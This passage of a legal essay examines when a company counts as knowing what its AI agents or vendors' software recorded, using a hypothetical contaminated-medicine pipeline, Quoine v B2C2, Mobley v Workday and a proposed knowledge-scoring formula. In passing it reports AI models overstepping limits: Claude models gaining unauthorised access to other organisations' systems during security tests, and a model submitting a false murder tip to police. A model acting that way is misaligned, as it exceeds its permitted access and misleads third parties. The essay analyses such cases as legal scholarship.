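If the distributor was responsible for reading suppliers' notices and paid X to do so, the exception for outsourced duties could also apply, because X was performing the distributor's own task. A court might then attribute X's knowledge to the distributor in the hospital's contract claim, even if X counts as knowing only because its software stored the notice. The patient still could not rely on that knowledge under section 826, as the second Audi case shows.

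Without the exception, a distributor faces less legal risk if it never asks to see its vendors' records. Some German writers would close this loophole for corporate groups by attributing a subsidiary's knowledge to its parent whenever the parent failed to secure access to it. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected the idea because a parent need not take more control over its subsidiary than it already has. That reason is weaker for a distributor, which chooses its vendors and can ask for access before signing a contract.

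## Whether an AI agent's records count as what a company knows

In version 1 of the medicine case, the distributor's computers hold a record that batch 114 is contaminated, but no human has read it. Under the existing doctrines, it is unclear whether the distributor knows about the contamination, because judges developed those doctrines for human minds.

The argument for counting the record as knowledge is that a company relies on an AI agent to read notices as it once relied on a clerk. A company is treated as knowing whatever its staff learn in their work, so it should also be treated as knowing what the agent recorded, namely that the batch is contaminated. Without some such rule, a company could reduce what it legally knows by replacing its clerks with software, even if the software read the same notices and kept better files.

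### The comparison with an employee

The claim about reliance is largely true as a description of how businesses work, and the law already lets software commit its user to a contract. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites two American statutes, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the E-SIGN Act, under which "electronic agents" can form contracts that no human reviews at the time. The decision to use the software counts as the intention a contract requires. But this rule protects the other party, who needs to know whether there is a deal. A company can be bound by terms that nobody there has seen, so the statutes are poor evidence that it knows what its software has read.

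Courts attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer partly because employees are supposed to pass on what is important. A clerk who reads that a medicine is contaminated will probably tell someone, even if the form has no space for it, but an AI agent may pass on only what its instructions call for.

The argument that a company knows whatever its staff learn depends on the local law on human employees. In England, the distributor would not have had a guilty mind just because a junior clerk had read the notice, so a record that only software has read can hardly give it one. The argument could affect the outcome in a court that follows *Bank of New England*.

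Critics mostly attack the claim that the agent "has" the fact. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay quote, describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks. They think the law should either ascribe intentions to such programs or hold people to a standard of reasonable behaviour. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also accept that software cannot have a guilty mind. Their example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber test car that was driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment.

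On the critics' view, the record of the contaminated batch is like an unopened letter in the post room. The distributor may have been careless to leave it there, but it did not know what the letter said. The comparison slightly understates the role of agent 1, which picked out the batch number, classified the problem and filed the result. That is most of what a records clerk does, but agent 1 did not realise that patients were in danger.

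Requiring a human to have read the records in every case would also cause a practical problem. According to Gervais and Nay, the law of several American states allows an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If only humans could know things, such a company might never legally know anything, and its owners could use it for any business where knowledge could create liability.

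### Stored, used and retrievable facts

People who say that an agent "has" a fact may mean different things. The fact may be stored, as the notice about batch 114 is in agent 1's records. The agent may have used it, meaning that the fact affected what the agent did. Or a person could have retrieved it, for instance by typing "114" into a search box.

A system can store information about a danger without identifying the danger. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car was in a collision that left a pedestrian trapped underneath it. As Mukherjee and Chang recount, the car's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision and did not register that anyone was under the car. The car then carried out its standard pull-over manoeuvre, dragging the pedestrian. Although the software had the necessary data and had processed them, it would be misleading to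 say that the car, or Cruise, knew at that moment that the car was dragging someone.

A stored fact can also be hard to retrieve. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Staff found three of them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the models did, but the agent missed a set of transcripts. The fourth incident dated from January 2026, but nobody noticed it until August at the earliest, when staff came across the missing transcripts while preparing material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, from which an automated first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to review.

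It would be strange to say that Anthropic had known about the fourth incident since January just because a transcript existed. The fact was at best "pigeon-holed", to use the English judge Devlin's term.

The case for treating a fact as the company's knowledge is much stronger if an agent used it. Suppose agent 3 had received the notice but issued the certificate anyway because its instructions ranked delivery dates above open notices. The distributor's system would then have acted on the information, and somebody would have chosen the ranking. A court would still need evidence that the notice affected the outcome, and an agent's own explanation of its reasoning may be unreliable. In version 1, though, agent 3 never received the notice, so even a court willing to treat facts used by software as the company's knowledge would have difficulty finding that the distributor knew its certificate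 was false.

If someone could have looked up a fact but didn't, that is normally evidence of carelessness rather than knowledge. The German duty to organise knowledge is an exception, but mainly in contract cases.

### Extended minds and legal fictions

Mihailis Diamantis, who criticises simply adding together what employees know, made the best-known case for counting a company's software as part of its mind. His 2020 article *The Extended Corporate Mind* builds on an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to record everything he needs to remember. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that he believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as other people do before they recall it. They reasoned that the notebook serves as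 his memory because he always carries it, consults it easily and trusts it.

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) summarises how legal scholars apply this idea to companies. They regard a company's servers, databases and algorithms as parts of its thinking, not merely as its tools. On this view, the company knows what those systems hold even if no employee does. This fits a company whose staff check the supplier database before every shipment and believe what they find there. It also means that a company can't avoid being treated as knowing something by replacing its clerks with software.

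The analogy is less convincing for a pipeline. A notebook gives back what Otto wrote in it, but a language model, as Perrier notes, may give a believable false answer. And the medicine distributor's certificates are based on agent 2's summary, not on agent 1's record. It is as if Otto wrote addresses in one notebook but always consulted a copy with some lines missing. Few people would say that he knows the missing addresses. The extended mind theory therefore gives clearer answers when a system works than when it fails, as the distributor's did.

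Gervais and Nay view legal intent as a tool that courts use to decide when a promise binds, who deserves blame and which risks need extra care. In their view, it has never been a report of someone's mental state, and they avoid the question of what software knows or intends. They would ask whether a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and they would attribute that conduct to the people and companies behind the system.

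Their contract example supports them well. In the 1954 American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm later claimed that he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Their criminal law example, *Morissette v. United States*, is weaker support. The Supreme Court would not let a man be convicted of stealing government property without proof of criminal intent. Gervais and Nay stress that juries usually infer intent from circumstances. But the jury still has to believe that the defendant had that intent, whereas the seller's real state of mind hardly mattered in *Lucy*.

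The functional approach is therefore easiest to accept where a rule protects reasonable reliance. The hospital relied on the distributor's certificate, and in a contract dispute a court could sensibly stop the distributor from arguing that only its software had read the notice. A prosecutor who accuses the distributor of lying needs to prove more than that the software read the notice, because the knowledge requirement is meant to separate liars from people who made a mistake.

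Mukherjee and Chang propose a legal fiction called "operational agency". A court would examine an AI system as if it were an agent to find evidence about the people who built and used it, but would never hold the software itself liable. The goals the system was designed to achieve would be evidence of what those people intended, its ability to predict outcomes would be evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards would be evidence of how careful they were.

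This is useful as a guide to evidence, and it resembles Bant's method of inferring a company's intentions from its systems. If a developer rewarded an agent for getting around copyright protection, that is good evidence of the developer's intentions. Mukherjee and Chang go further on foresight. If a system flags a risk in its logs, they would treat the developer as having constructive knowledge of it, meaning knowledge that a reasonable person in the same position would have had. They compare this to a drug company that cannot call a side effect unforeseeable when its own trial data predicted it.

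The comparison works if somebody was supposed to read the logs. But the court cases cited as precedent involve documents that people wrote and presumably understood, such as an internal study of breast implants and Ford's cost-benefit analyses of fuel systems. A software-written log entry that nobody opened shows at most that the developer could have known. In the medicine case, that would help the patient prove negligence, but it would not prove that anyone knowingly issued a false certificate.

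They also suggest that a developer may have constructive knowledge of risks described in the model's training data, although they leave the limits to the courts. Taken literally, this is much too broad. In version 4, two approved substitutions are dangerous only in combination. If one pharmacology paper among billions of web pages had described the reaction, the model's developer would be treated as able to foresee it, even though it had no idea that anyone would use the model to choose medicines.

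### Trades at 250 times the market rate

Judges have had to decide what a company knew when its software acted alone. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. Quoine also placed most of the standing orders on the exchange, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which stopped placing new orders for trades between bitcoin and ether. The program gave no warning because its error alert was switched off. Over the next six days the existing orders ran out.

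B2C2, a trading firm, also used software to trade on the exchange. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed the software to keep running even if it found too few orders to calculate a price. It would then use a "deep price", and it offered to sell one ether for 10 bitcoin when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On the night of 19 April, Quoine's system calculated from the nearly empty order book that two customers could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's. In thirteen trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

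Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had been mistaken about the price. Under Singapore's common law, such a mistake makes a contract void if the other side actually knew about it. Under equity, a more flexible set of rules, a court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known about the mistake and acted unconscionably. The court therefore had to decide what B2C2 knew while nobody there was watching the trades.

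Four of the five judges looked at what the programmer knew. B2C2's software was "deterministic", meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so the judges reasoned that they could trace its actions back to the person who designed it to act that way. They asked whether Boonen had set the deep price knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. They also considered anything that he or others running the software had learned before the trades.

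Boonen won on both points. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and the majority held that he could not have foreseen the "perfect storm" that followed. They also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract, so the common law argument failed in any event.

The majority's approach is hard to reconcile with the view that a company knows whatever data its software holds. B2C2's software read the exchange's order book and used the deep price because there were too few orders. If the software's data had counted as B2C2's knowledge, B2C2 would have known before the trades that the market had dried up. The majority instead looked for evidence that Boonen or B2C2 had become aware of this, and found none.

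Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He reasoned that any human who saw them would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 realised it at 6.15 the next morning, when it sent Quoine a message headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought equity could intervene against a party that tried to keep the benefit of a mistake after discovering it.

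The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human looking over the trades, because the parties had chosen to trade without one. That is a fair reply for the night of the trades, but it is less persuasive for the next morning, when B2C2 really did know and there was no need to imagine anyone. Mance's approach seems reasonable for deciding who keeps a windfall. It would be much harder to justify convicting the medicine distributor because an imaginary employee would have understood a notice that no real employee had seen.

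The majority's test works much less well for AI agents. The Singapore Court of Appeal stressed that B2C2's software did only what its programmer had told it to do and could not develop its own responses. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same input and choose steps that nobody specified, so a judge cannot reliably trace its action back to a person's decision. *Quoine* leaves open how the law should treat such agents. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this question under Singapore's law of mistake, concentrating on unpredictable algorithms that run without human involvement.

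It is also unclear who counts as an agent's programmer. One company trained the model, another built the agent, and an employee of the operator may have written its instructions in ordinary English. The majority also required Boonen to have foreseen only the type of mistake, not the precise one. Everyone who builds AI agents knows that the agents' summaries sometimes leave things out. If that is specific enough, every developer counts as knowing in advance about every omission, including the one that injured the patient. But hardly any developer will know enough if they must have expected agent 2 to drop contamination notices in particular.

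The rule about timing adapts better. The majority counted what the person running the software learned up to the moment of the contract. If the distributor's manager discovered on Monday that agent 2 was dropping notices and still let the pipeline run on Tuesday, a court could count that knowledge without deciding who programmed the agents.

### Perrier's formula

Perrier proposes scoring how well a company could have established a fact, and treating the company as knowing it if the score is high enough. The formula is not law, but it makes clear what would follow from counting retrievable facts as things the company knows.

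Each route by which a company could establish a fact receives a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 + T/τ)^-1 × (1 − total error)

T is the average time the search takes, and τ (the Greek letter tau) is a reference time that somebody has to choose to suit the context. The total error combines the chance that the search misses the record, the chance that the AI model misstates it, and the chance that the final check gets it wrong:

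total error = 1 − (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − verification error)

Suppose the distributor has an AI search tool that can report in 2 seconds whether a batch has an open notice, and its three error rates are 5%, 10% and 2%. With a reference time of one hour, the formula's speed term is almost 1. The reliability term is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.84, so the score is also about 0.84. Perrier sets the threshold for knowledge at 0.7 in a small simulation. By that standard, the distributor knows about the notice.

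A competitor keeps its notices on paper. An employee takes 20 hours to search them but makes a mistake only 2% of the time. The score is 1/21 × 0.98, or about 0.05, so the competitor does not know about its notice, even though its search is far more accurate.

This result depends heavily on the reference time. If a court thought 100 hours was a sensible standard before certifying a medicine, the paper search would score about 0.82 and the competitor would count as knowing after all. In Perrier's simulation, an old-fashioned company found the right documents without error in about six seconds but scored only 0.63, while a company with modern software took about two seconds and scored 0.83. A four-second difference seems too small to decide whether a company knows something.

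A company's overall score is the score of its best available route. This is sensible because otherwise a distributor with a good search tool could escape fault by showing that it had used a bad one. In version 1, if anyone could have searched agent 1's records directly, the score of 0.84 would count even though agent 2's summary had left out the notice.

The rule gives a company a reason to close its best route to its records. Suppose the only way to reach them is through an agent that drops 30% of the notices. The score falls to 0.84 × 0.7, or about 0.59. This is below the threshold, so the distributor no longer counts as knowing about the notice because its system has become worse.

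Perrier says a company may be wilfully blind if it disables a search index because the index contains incriminating records, and reckless if it runs a system despite evidence of a dangerous error rate. Neither category covers a distributor that bought a poor system because it was cheap and never thought about the consequences. Perrier would call that company negligent if it could find too few of the legally relevant facts. That description is reasonable, but it means that a company with a worse system faces a less serious accusation.

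In one of Perrier's examples, a bank misses a money-laundering scheme because it kept an old detection system to save money, although it had the data and staff to build a better one. Perrier suggests a regulator could argue that the bank had constructive knowledge of the scheme. That argument removes the incentive to keep bad systems, but it counts software that does not exist among the bank's "available" routes. The score then measures what the bank should have built, which is a question of negligence.

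Testing creates a similar problem, because a company that tests less counts as knowing less. Perrier would use a cautious upper estimate of each error rate, which is higher when there has been less testing. If an agent loses 5% of notices in testing, one of the statistical bounds Perrier suggests, at 95% confidence, gives an estimate of about 9% after a test on 1,000 notices but about 17% after a test on 100. The higher estimate lowers the company's score. Perrier partly corrects for this by treating a complete failure to test a high-stakes system as evidence of recklessness.

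The multiplication also assumes that the three kinds of error are independent, so that one is no more likely when another has occurred. Perrier acknowledges this and recommends measuring the combined error directly where the assumption fails. The assumption makes little difference in the distributor's example, because the total error must lie between 10%, if the failures overlap as much as possible, and 17%, if they never overlap. The score therefore stays between about 0.83 and 0.90. The assumption matters more in a long pipeline. If two agents each drop 30% of notices independently, 49% get through both, compared with 70% if the agents run on the same model and drop the same notices.

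Checking also lowers a company's score in this formula. If the distributor removed the final check and the other error rates stayed the same, its score would rise from 0.84 to about 0.85. The formula includes the checker's own mistakes but leaves out the mistakes it catches, unless somebody measures the other error rates again after the check.

All these scores describe what a company could have found out. Under Perrier, a company has actual knowledge only if it ran the search. In one example, a medical device maker's monitoring software reports a failure rate of 0.1%, twice the permitted limit, and the company actually knows that its device may be defective. The example does not require anyone to read the report. By the same reasoning, agent 1's record could give the distributor actual knowledge that batch 114 was contaminated, if agent 1 had proved reliable in tests.

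This is quite attractive for a device maker that set up the software to watch for defects, since it would be absurd to let the company escape liability by ignoring its own alarm. That software was meant to warn somebody, whereas agent 1's record is more like a routine file entry. The two cases would be much closer if the distributor had programmed agent 1 to send urgent notices to its head of quality and she had never opened them.

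### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A recent case shows how much the date on which a company counts as knowing something depends on the theory applied. On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to generate example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The model filled in a form on a police website. The form indicated that the sender might have information about a murder listed there, according to WPXI's report of the same title (2026).

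Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which relies on reporting by other news outlets. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report does not name the organisations involved, but one of its four categories is Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal.

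If a company knows only what some human there knows, Anthropic learned of the tip in the second half of September at the earliest. If its stored records are part of its mind, it knew on 18 July, assuming its systems logged the session. On Perrier's approach, the answer depends on how quickly and reliably the company could have found the session among its records. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, which it described in September, suggests that it had powerful tools. But that search looked for unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and until someone suspected that a model might contact the police, there was no obvious reason to search for such contact.

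The answer should depend on why the question is being asked. If the aim is to decide whether Anthropic warned the police quickly enough, counting from the day an employee read the record would favour a company that never reads its records. It would be better to count from the day a reasonably careful company would have found the tip. A company that lets a model act on randomly chosen real websites has good reason to check soon afterwards what the model submitted.

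Whether the company knowingly made a false statement depends only on what it knew on 18 July. The people who set the task presumably knew that the model would act on real webpages. Nothing in the published accounts suggests they knew it would offer information about a murder.

Even if the log counted as the company's knowledge, it would show what the model entered in the form, but somebody would still have to work out that the model had no information about the murder. The medicine distributor's records are more damaging because they contain both the certificate and the notice that contradicts it.

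## Why the law rarely combines knowledge across separate companies

In version 2 of the medicine case, vendor X's records contain the warning, vendor Y's agent leaves it out of the summary, and the distributor certifies the batch. If a single company's employees had done this, an American court might combine what they knew. But courts use the collective knowledge doctrine to decide what *one* company knew, and the argument for it is weaker across several companies. The First Circuit combined the knowledge of the bank's employees because the bank itself had divided up their work, whereas the distributor cannot order Y's staff to read X's records.

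Separate companies have no general duty to tell each other what they know. The law treats even closely connected companies as separate. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), an English case that Bant discusses, the House of Lords held that a company was not automatically the agent of the bootmaker who owned almost all its shares and was its sole director. A vendor is even less likely to be its customer's agent just because the two do business together.

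### From agent to principal

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. A computer program cannot be a legal agent, as Kleinberger (2011) notes, but the companies that run the AI agents in the medicine case may be.

Section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a principal as having notice of any fact its agent "knows or has reason to know", if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, describes a 2018 case in which a manufacturer had printed its terms, including an arbitration clause, on packages of roof shingles. The homeowners' roofers had opened the packages, so the Eleventh Circuit held that the homeowners could not claim ignorance of the terms.

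*When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003), by the lead drafter of that Restatement, gives the example of an art collector who hires an agent to buy land. The agent discovers that someone else has a claim to it but keeps quiet, because he earns his commission only if the sale goes through. The law treats the collector as knowing about the claim. Otherwise, principals could benefit from hiring agents who understood what not to tell them, and outsiders could rarely prove that understanding.

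Suppose X and Y are both the distributor's legal agents. A manager at X has read the notice about batch 114, and an engineer at Y knows that Y's software sometimes drops notices. The law treats the distributor as knowing both facts, because X's job was to read notices and Y's was to summarise them. A court can combine what the two outside companies knew, but it can attribute the combined knowledge only to the company that hired them both.

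DeMott explains that courts do not normally treat an agent as knowing what its principal knows, because the agent would then risk liability whenever its principal had more information. X's knowledge could reach Y only through the distributor, so it presumably stops there. Y does not count as knowing about batch 114, nor does X count as knowing that Y drops notices.

Some American courts have made an exception under the federal debt collection statute, which limits debt collectors' contact with debtors they know have lawyers. If the creditor knows about the lawyer and doesn't tell its collector, these courts treat the collector as knowing too. They reason that creditors could otherwise defeat the statute by keeping quiet. A court might interpret a statute on medicine warnings the same way, depending on the statute's purpose.

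If no human at X has read the notice, a court must first decide whether X itself knows about it. DeMott distinguishes what an agent has reason to know from what the agent would have learned by doing the job properly. An estate agent who sees sawdust around a house's foundations has reason to know about termites, and her knowledge passes to the seller. If she never inspects the house, no knowledge passes, although the seller may still be liable if he owed the buyer an inspection and left it to her. A notice that only X's software has read is perhaps closer to the second case, where no knowledge passes.

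The rules on formal notices avoid this difficulty. If X has authority to receive notices for the distributor, a formal notice given to X takes effect against the distributor whether or not X passes it on, so a court would not have to decide what X's software knew. This could settle a dispute between the supplier and the distributor over who warned whom, but it would not prove that the distributor lied to the hospital.

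X may also read notices for the distributor's competitors. According to DeMott, most American courts disregard where an agent learned a fact, unless the agent owed someone else a duty to keep it secret. English courts have paid more attention to the source. In 1884 one refused to treat a company as knowing something its secretary had heard at a family gathering on the day of a relative's funeral. If X learned about batch 114 from a competitor's confidential file, the distributor would probably not count as knowing about the batch in either country.

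Even when the law attributes an agent's knowledge to the principal, it may not attribute dishonesty. In another of DeMott's examples, an agent sells a painting as a Vermeer, knowing it is a forgery, and his innocent principal is liable for the fraud. That agent made the false statement and had the whole guilty mind, whereas in version 2 X knew the truth and the distributor made the statement. A prosecutor in the United States would still have to prove that the distributor acted wilfully, and an English judge following *Armstrong v Strain* would not find deceit.

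### Vendors as independent contractors

Vendors' contracts often call the vendor an independent contractor. The label matters because companies are not usually vicariously liable for contractors, but a contractor can still be a legal agent. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Cheng-chi Chang (2026) cites an appeals court that contrasted the "minimal level of control" needed for agency with the much greater control that makes an agent an employee. The roofers in the shingle case were presumably also contractors.

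The parties also cannot decide by contract whether a vendor is an agent. Under section 1.02 of the Restatement, courts look at whether the vendor actually agreed to act for the customer and under its control, whatever the contract calls the relationship. Bant reports that an Australian court took the same approach to college recruiters whose contracts expressly excluded agency. Vendors and customers can still agree on which of them bears a loss, but the law firm FKKS notes that such agreements do not bind consumers or regulators.

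But many vendors aren't agents. A company that licenses the same software to a thousand customers may be acting only for itself, like a manufacturer of filing cabinets. X is more likely to be an agent if the distributor pays it to read suppliers' notices and decide which matter, because it is then doing the distributor's own work.

### Mobley v. Workday

A court in California is considering when a software vendor becomes its customers' agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's platform to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. He relied on federal discrimination statutes that apply to employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agent.

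In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that Workday was the employers' agent, since they had allegedly handed it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. She wrote that the software took part in the decision rather than applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to a wish to avoid loopholes in liability.

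The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the claims of disparate impact to proceed. A practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended this. The applicants do not have to prove that Workday knew its software had this effect. If Workday is liable, it is liable directly, because the statutes treat an employer's agent as an employer. *Mobley* could therefore make vendors responsible for much of what their software does without attributing one party's knowledge to another.

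If the ruling treats Workday as the employers' agent under ordinary agency law, section 5.03 might treat each employer as knowing what Workday knows about how its software ranks older applicants. The judge did not address this possibility. Chang argues that the ruling rests on ordinary agency law, not on federal guidance about AI hiring tools that the government withdrew in January 2025. If Chang is right, the same reasoning could apply to vendors in other industries.

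Control is the difficult part of the argument, because the employers cannot see how the software reaches its recommendations. Chang replies that they can still switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. But customers have similar powers over many suppliers. A restaurant can cancel its laundry service and send back badly washed tablecloths, and few people would call the laundry its agent. Chang's other test, whether the vendor takes part in the customer's decision or only supplies a tool, is more useful. X and Y would probably count as taking part, because they decide which warnings reach the person or software that certifies a batch.

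The case is still far from a verdict. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for applicants to join the age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 22 June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the claims later added to the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One of those claims is that the software screens out disabled people by using signs such as employment gaps.

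On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse permission for class actions that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions. Workday says two different companies built the three features at issue and each customer configures them. It also argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday was an agent. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday was an agent or that its software discriminated.

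### Conspiracy and aiding

Two companies can also share responsibility if they conspired to commit a wrong or if one helped the other commit it. Conspiracy requires an agreement to do something unlawful. X, Y and the distributor agreed to run a pipeline, but they did not agree to certify contaminated medicine. Someone who aids a wrong doesn't have to agree to anything, but normally has to know the facts that make the other person's conduct wrong.

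The UK Supreme Court applied this requirement in *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed*, which Bant cites. A company can infringe a trade mark without knowing it, but a director who helps it do so is liable as an accessory only if he knows the essential facts. Mobley also accused Workday of aiding and abetting discrimination under California law, but the judge dismissed that claim in 2024, Labor and Employment Law Insights reports.

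Suppose an engineer at X noticed that the distributor had certified batch 114 despite the notice in X's records. Someone at X would then know the whole truth. If X then helped the distributor issue more certificates for the same batch, a prosecutor could argue that X was aiding a crime, but would still have to show that someone at the distributor was guilty. Staying silent about a certificate already issued would usually not be enough to make X guilty of aiding.

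Knowledge can also pass between companies through a person who works for both. In *Productivity Partners*, Blake Wills held senior posts at both the college and its parent company. Because he knew about the misconduct, the parent was liable as an accessory too. Something similar may be possible in Germany, where some directors sat on the boards of both Volkswagen and Porsche SE, but unrelated vendors seldom share executives.

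### Systems that span several companies

Bant's 2025 article offers a way to judge cooperating companies without finding such a person. She argues that a corporate group, or a looser network of independent firms, can operate as one coordinated system, and that the system then shows the state of mind of whichever company adopted it, usually the parent. She doesn't propose that the group itself has a mind.

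Her best evidence comes from Australian colleges that relied on outside recruiters. The Australian Institute of Professional Education hired 35 firms, which used an unknown number of subcontractors. The institute dismissed firms that signed up too few students, but it did not train recruiters in consumer law and changed little after many complaints. The judge said that some recruiters' conduct could be part of the institute's enrolment system even if it was not legally the institute's own. But the chief executive knew about the complaints, so the judge did not have to rely on the system alone.

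Critics worry that this reasoning would undermine limited liability, the principle that a company's owners do not have to pay its debts. In *Briggs v James Hardie*, an Australian case about an asbestos mine, a judge warned that making parent companies liable whenever they controlled a subsidiary would leave the principle "in tatters". In a later case, a worker contracted asbestosis at a factory in New Zealand. A trial judge held that two Australian companies in the same group owed him a duty of care because they had influenced how the factory was run. The appeal court disagreed, partly because it found liability for such influence hard to distinguish from making the holding company liable for owning 95% of the shares.

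Bant answers that the parent would be liable for its own system, not for its subsidiary's debts. She would treat share ownership only as possible evidence of who ran the system. This answer is good if the parent wrote the factory's safety rules, but less helpful if it merely could have insisted on better ones.

The argument is also harder to apply to a pipeline of unrelated vendors. The colleges chose how to pay their recruiters and could dismiss them, but the distributor may be renting X's service on X's standard terms. X could just as well describe the distributor as one small part of X's system. Bant accepts that the company must have some control over the outsider's role, and a customer with no say over the software may not have enough control.

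Even if the pipeline is the distributor's system, the evidence that the distributor knew about batch 114 is no stronger than in version 1. Bant's discussion of supply chains suggests a more realistic use of this idea. She describes a retailer that sells very cheap clothes from a country known for forced labour and never checks its suppliers. She argues that it has chosen not to ask, which is worse than carelessness. Similarly, a distributor that picked the cheapest summarising agent, knowing that cheap ones lose warnings, could be reckless about false certificates in general.

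### Chains assembled at run time

In version 2, the distributor at least chose X and Y. Srinivasan argues in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that such choices are disappearing. An orchestrating agent can now divide a job and select other companies' agents while the job is running. No human chooses the combination, and the business that requested the work may not know which companies took part. Srinivasan thinks this disrupts several rules at once.

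Courts use the rules on component parts to help decide whether the maker of a part or the company that assembled the finished product is liable for a defect. These rules assume that somebody chose the parts in advance. If an orchestrator selects Y's agent automatically during a task, it is unclear whether the orchestrator's developer "assembled" a product containing that agent. Srinivasan is right that this is a new question, though the developer did write the software that makes the selection. A court could reasonably hold a company responsible for its policy of letting its orchestrator use any summarising agent on the market.

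An employer can be liable for a delivery driver's careless turn without having authorised that turn, and principals often let someone else choose their helpers. She therefore goes too far in arguing that *respondeat superior* requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that this authorisation breaks down when one company's software calls another's. The more serious problem is that Y may not have agreed to act for the distributor, as it must to be the distributor's legal agent. If Y agreed only to answer automated requests from anyone who pays, section 5.03 does not attribute Y's knowledge to the distributor.

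Srinivasan also considers the rules on joint wrongdoers, which can make several companies liable for the same harm. A victim usually has to show how each company contributed, and may be unable to do so without a record of what passed between the agents. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not determine which of three companies should pay.

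Srinivasan wants records of each handoff, verifiable identities for agents, and legislation that settles who pays when no human chose the chain. Legislators could make all the developers liable for the whole loss, divide it according to fault, or presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption would give the patient an obvious company to sue, but it could be unfair to a developer whose orchestrator passed the full notice to Y's agent, which then dropped it. However, that developer may be the only company able to show what happened.

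### Contracts that require companies to report incidents

Companies can agree by contract to share information that the law does not require them to share. The distributor could require X to report every contamination notice within an hour, and Y to report any failure that might have removed a warning. If the distributor's head of quality reads X's report, she knows about batch 114, and a court does not need to attribute X's knowledge to the distributor.

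The case is harder when X should have sent a report but didn't. If X is the distributor's legal agent, a court applying section 5.03 can treat the distributor as knowing what X knew, even though X didn't report it. If X is only a supplier, its promise to report does not by itself make it an agent. The distributor can sue X for breaking the contract, but the distributor still does not count as knowing what X failed to report. The patient is not a party to the contract and may be unable to enforce it, although the promise could help her show what precautions the companies thought necessary.

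The contract could also require the distributor to pass X's warnings on to Y. If the distributor failed to, Y might still not count as knowing about them. In the debt collection cases, courts were protecting the purpose of a statute, and a private agreement gives them less reason to make an exception.

Reporting duties can also discourage companies from investigating. If Y must report every failure it "knows of", it can avoid awkward reports by testing less. The distributor may prefer not to receive the reports, because its managers are safer from a fraud charge if they don't know that Y drops notices. Agency law reduces this advantage by treating a principal as knowing what its agent knew. But that gives the distributor a reason to keep its vendors from becoming its agents, or to define their tasks so narrowly that awkward facts fall outside them.

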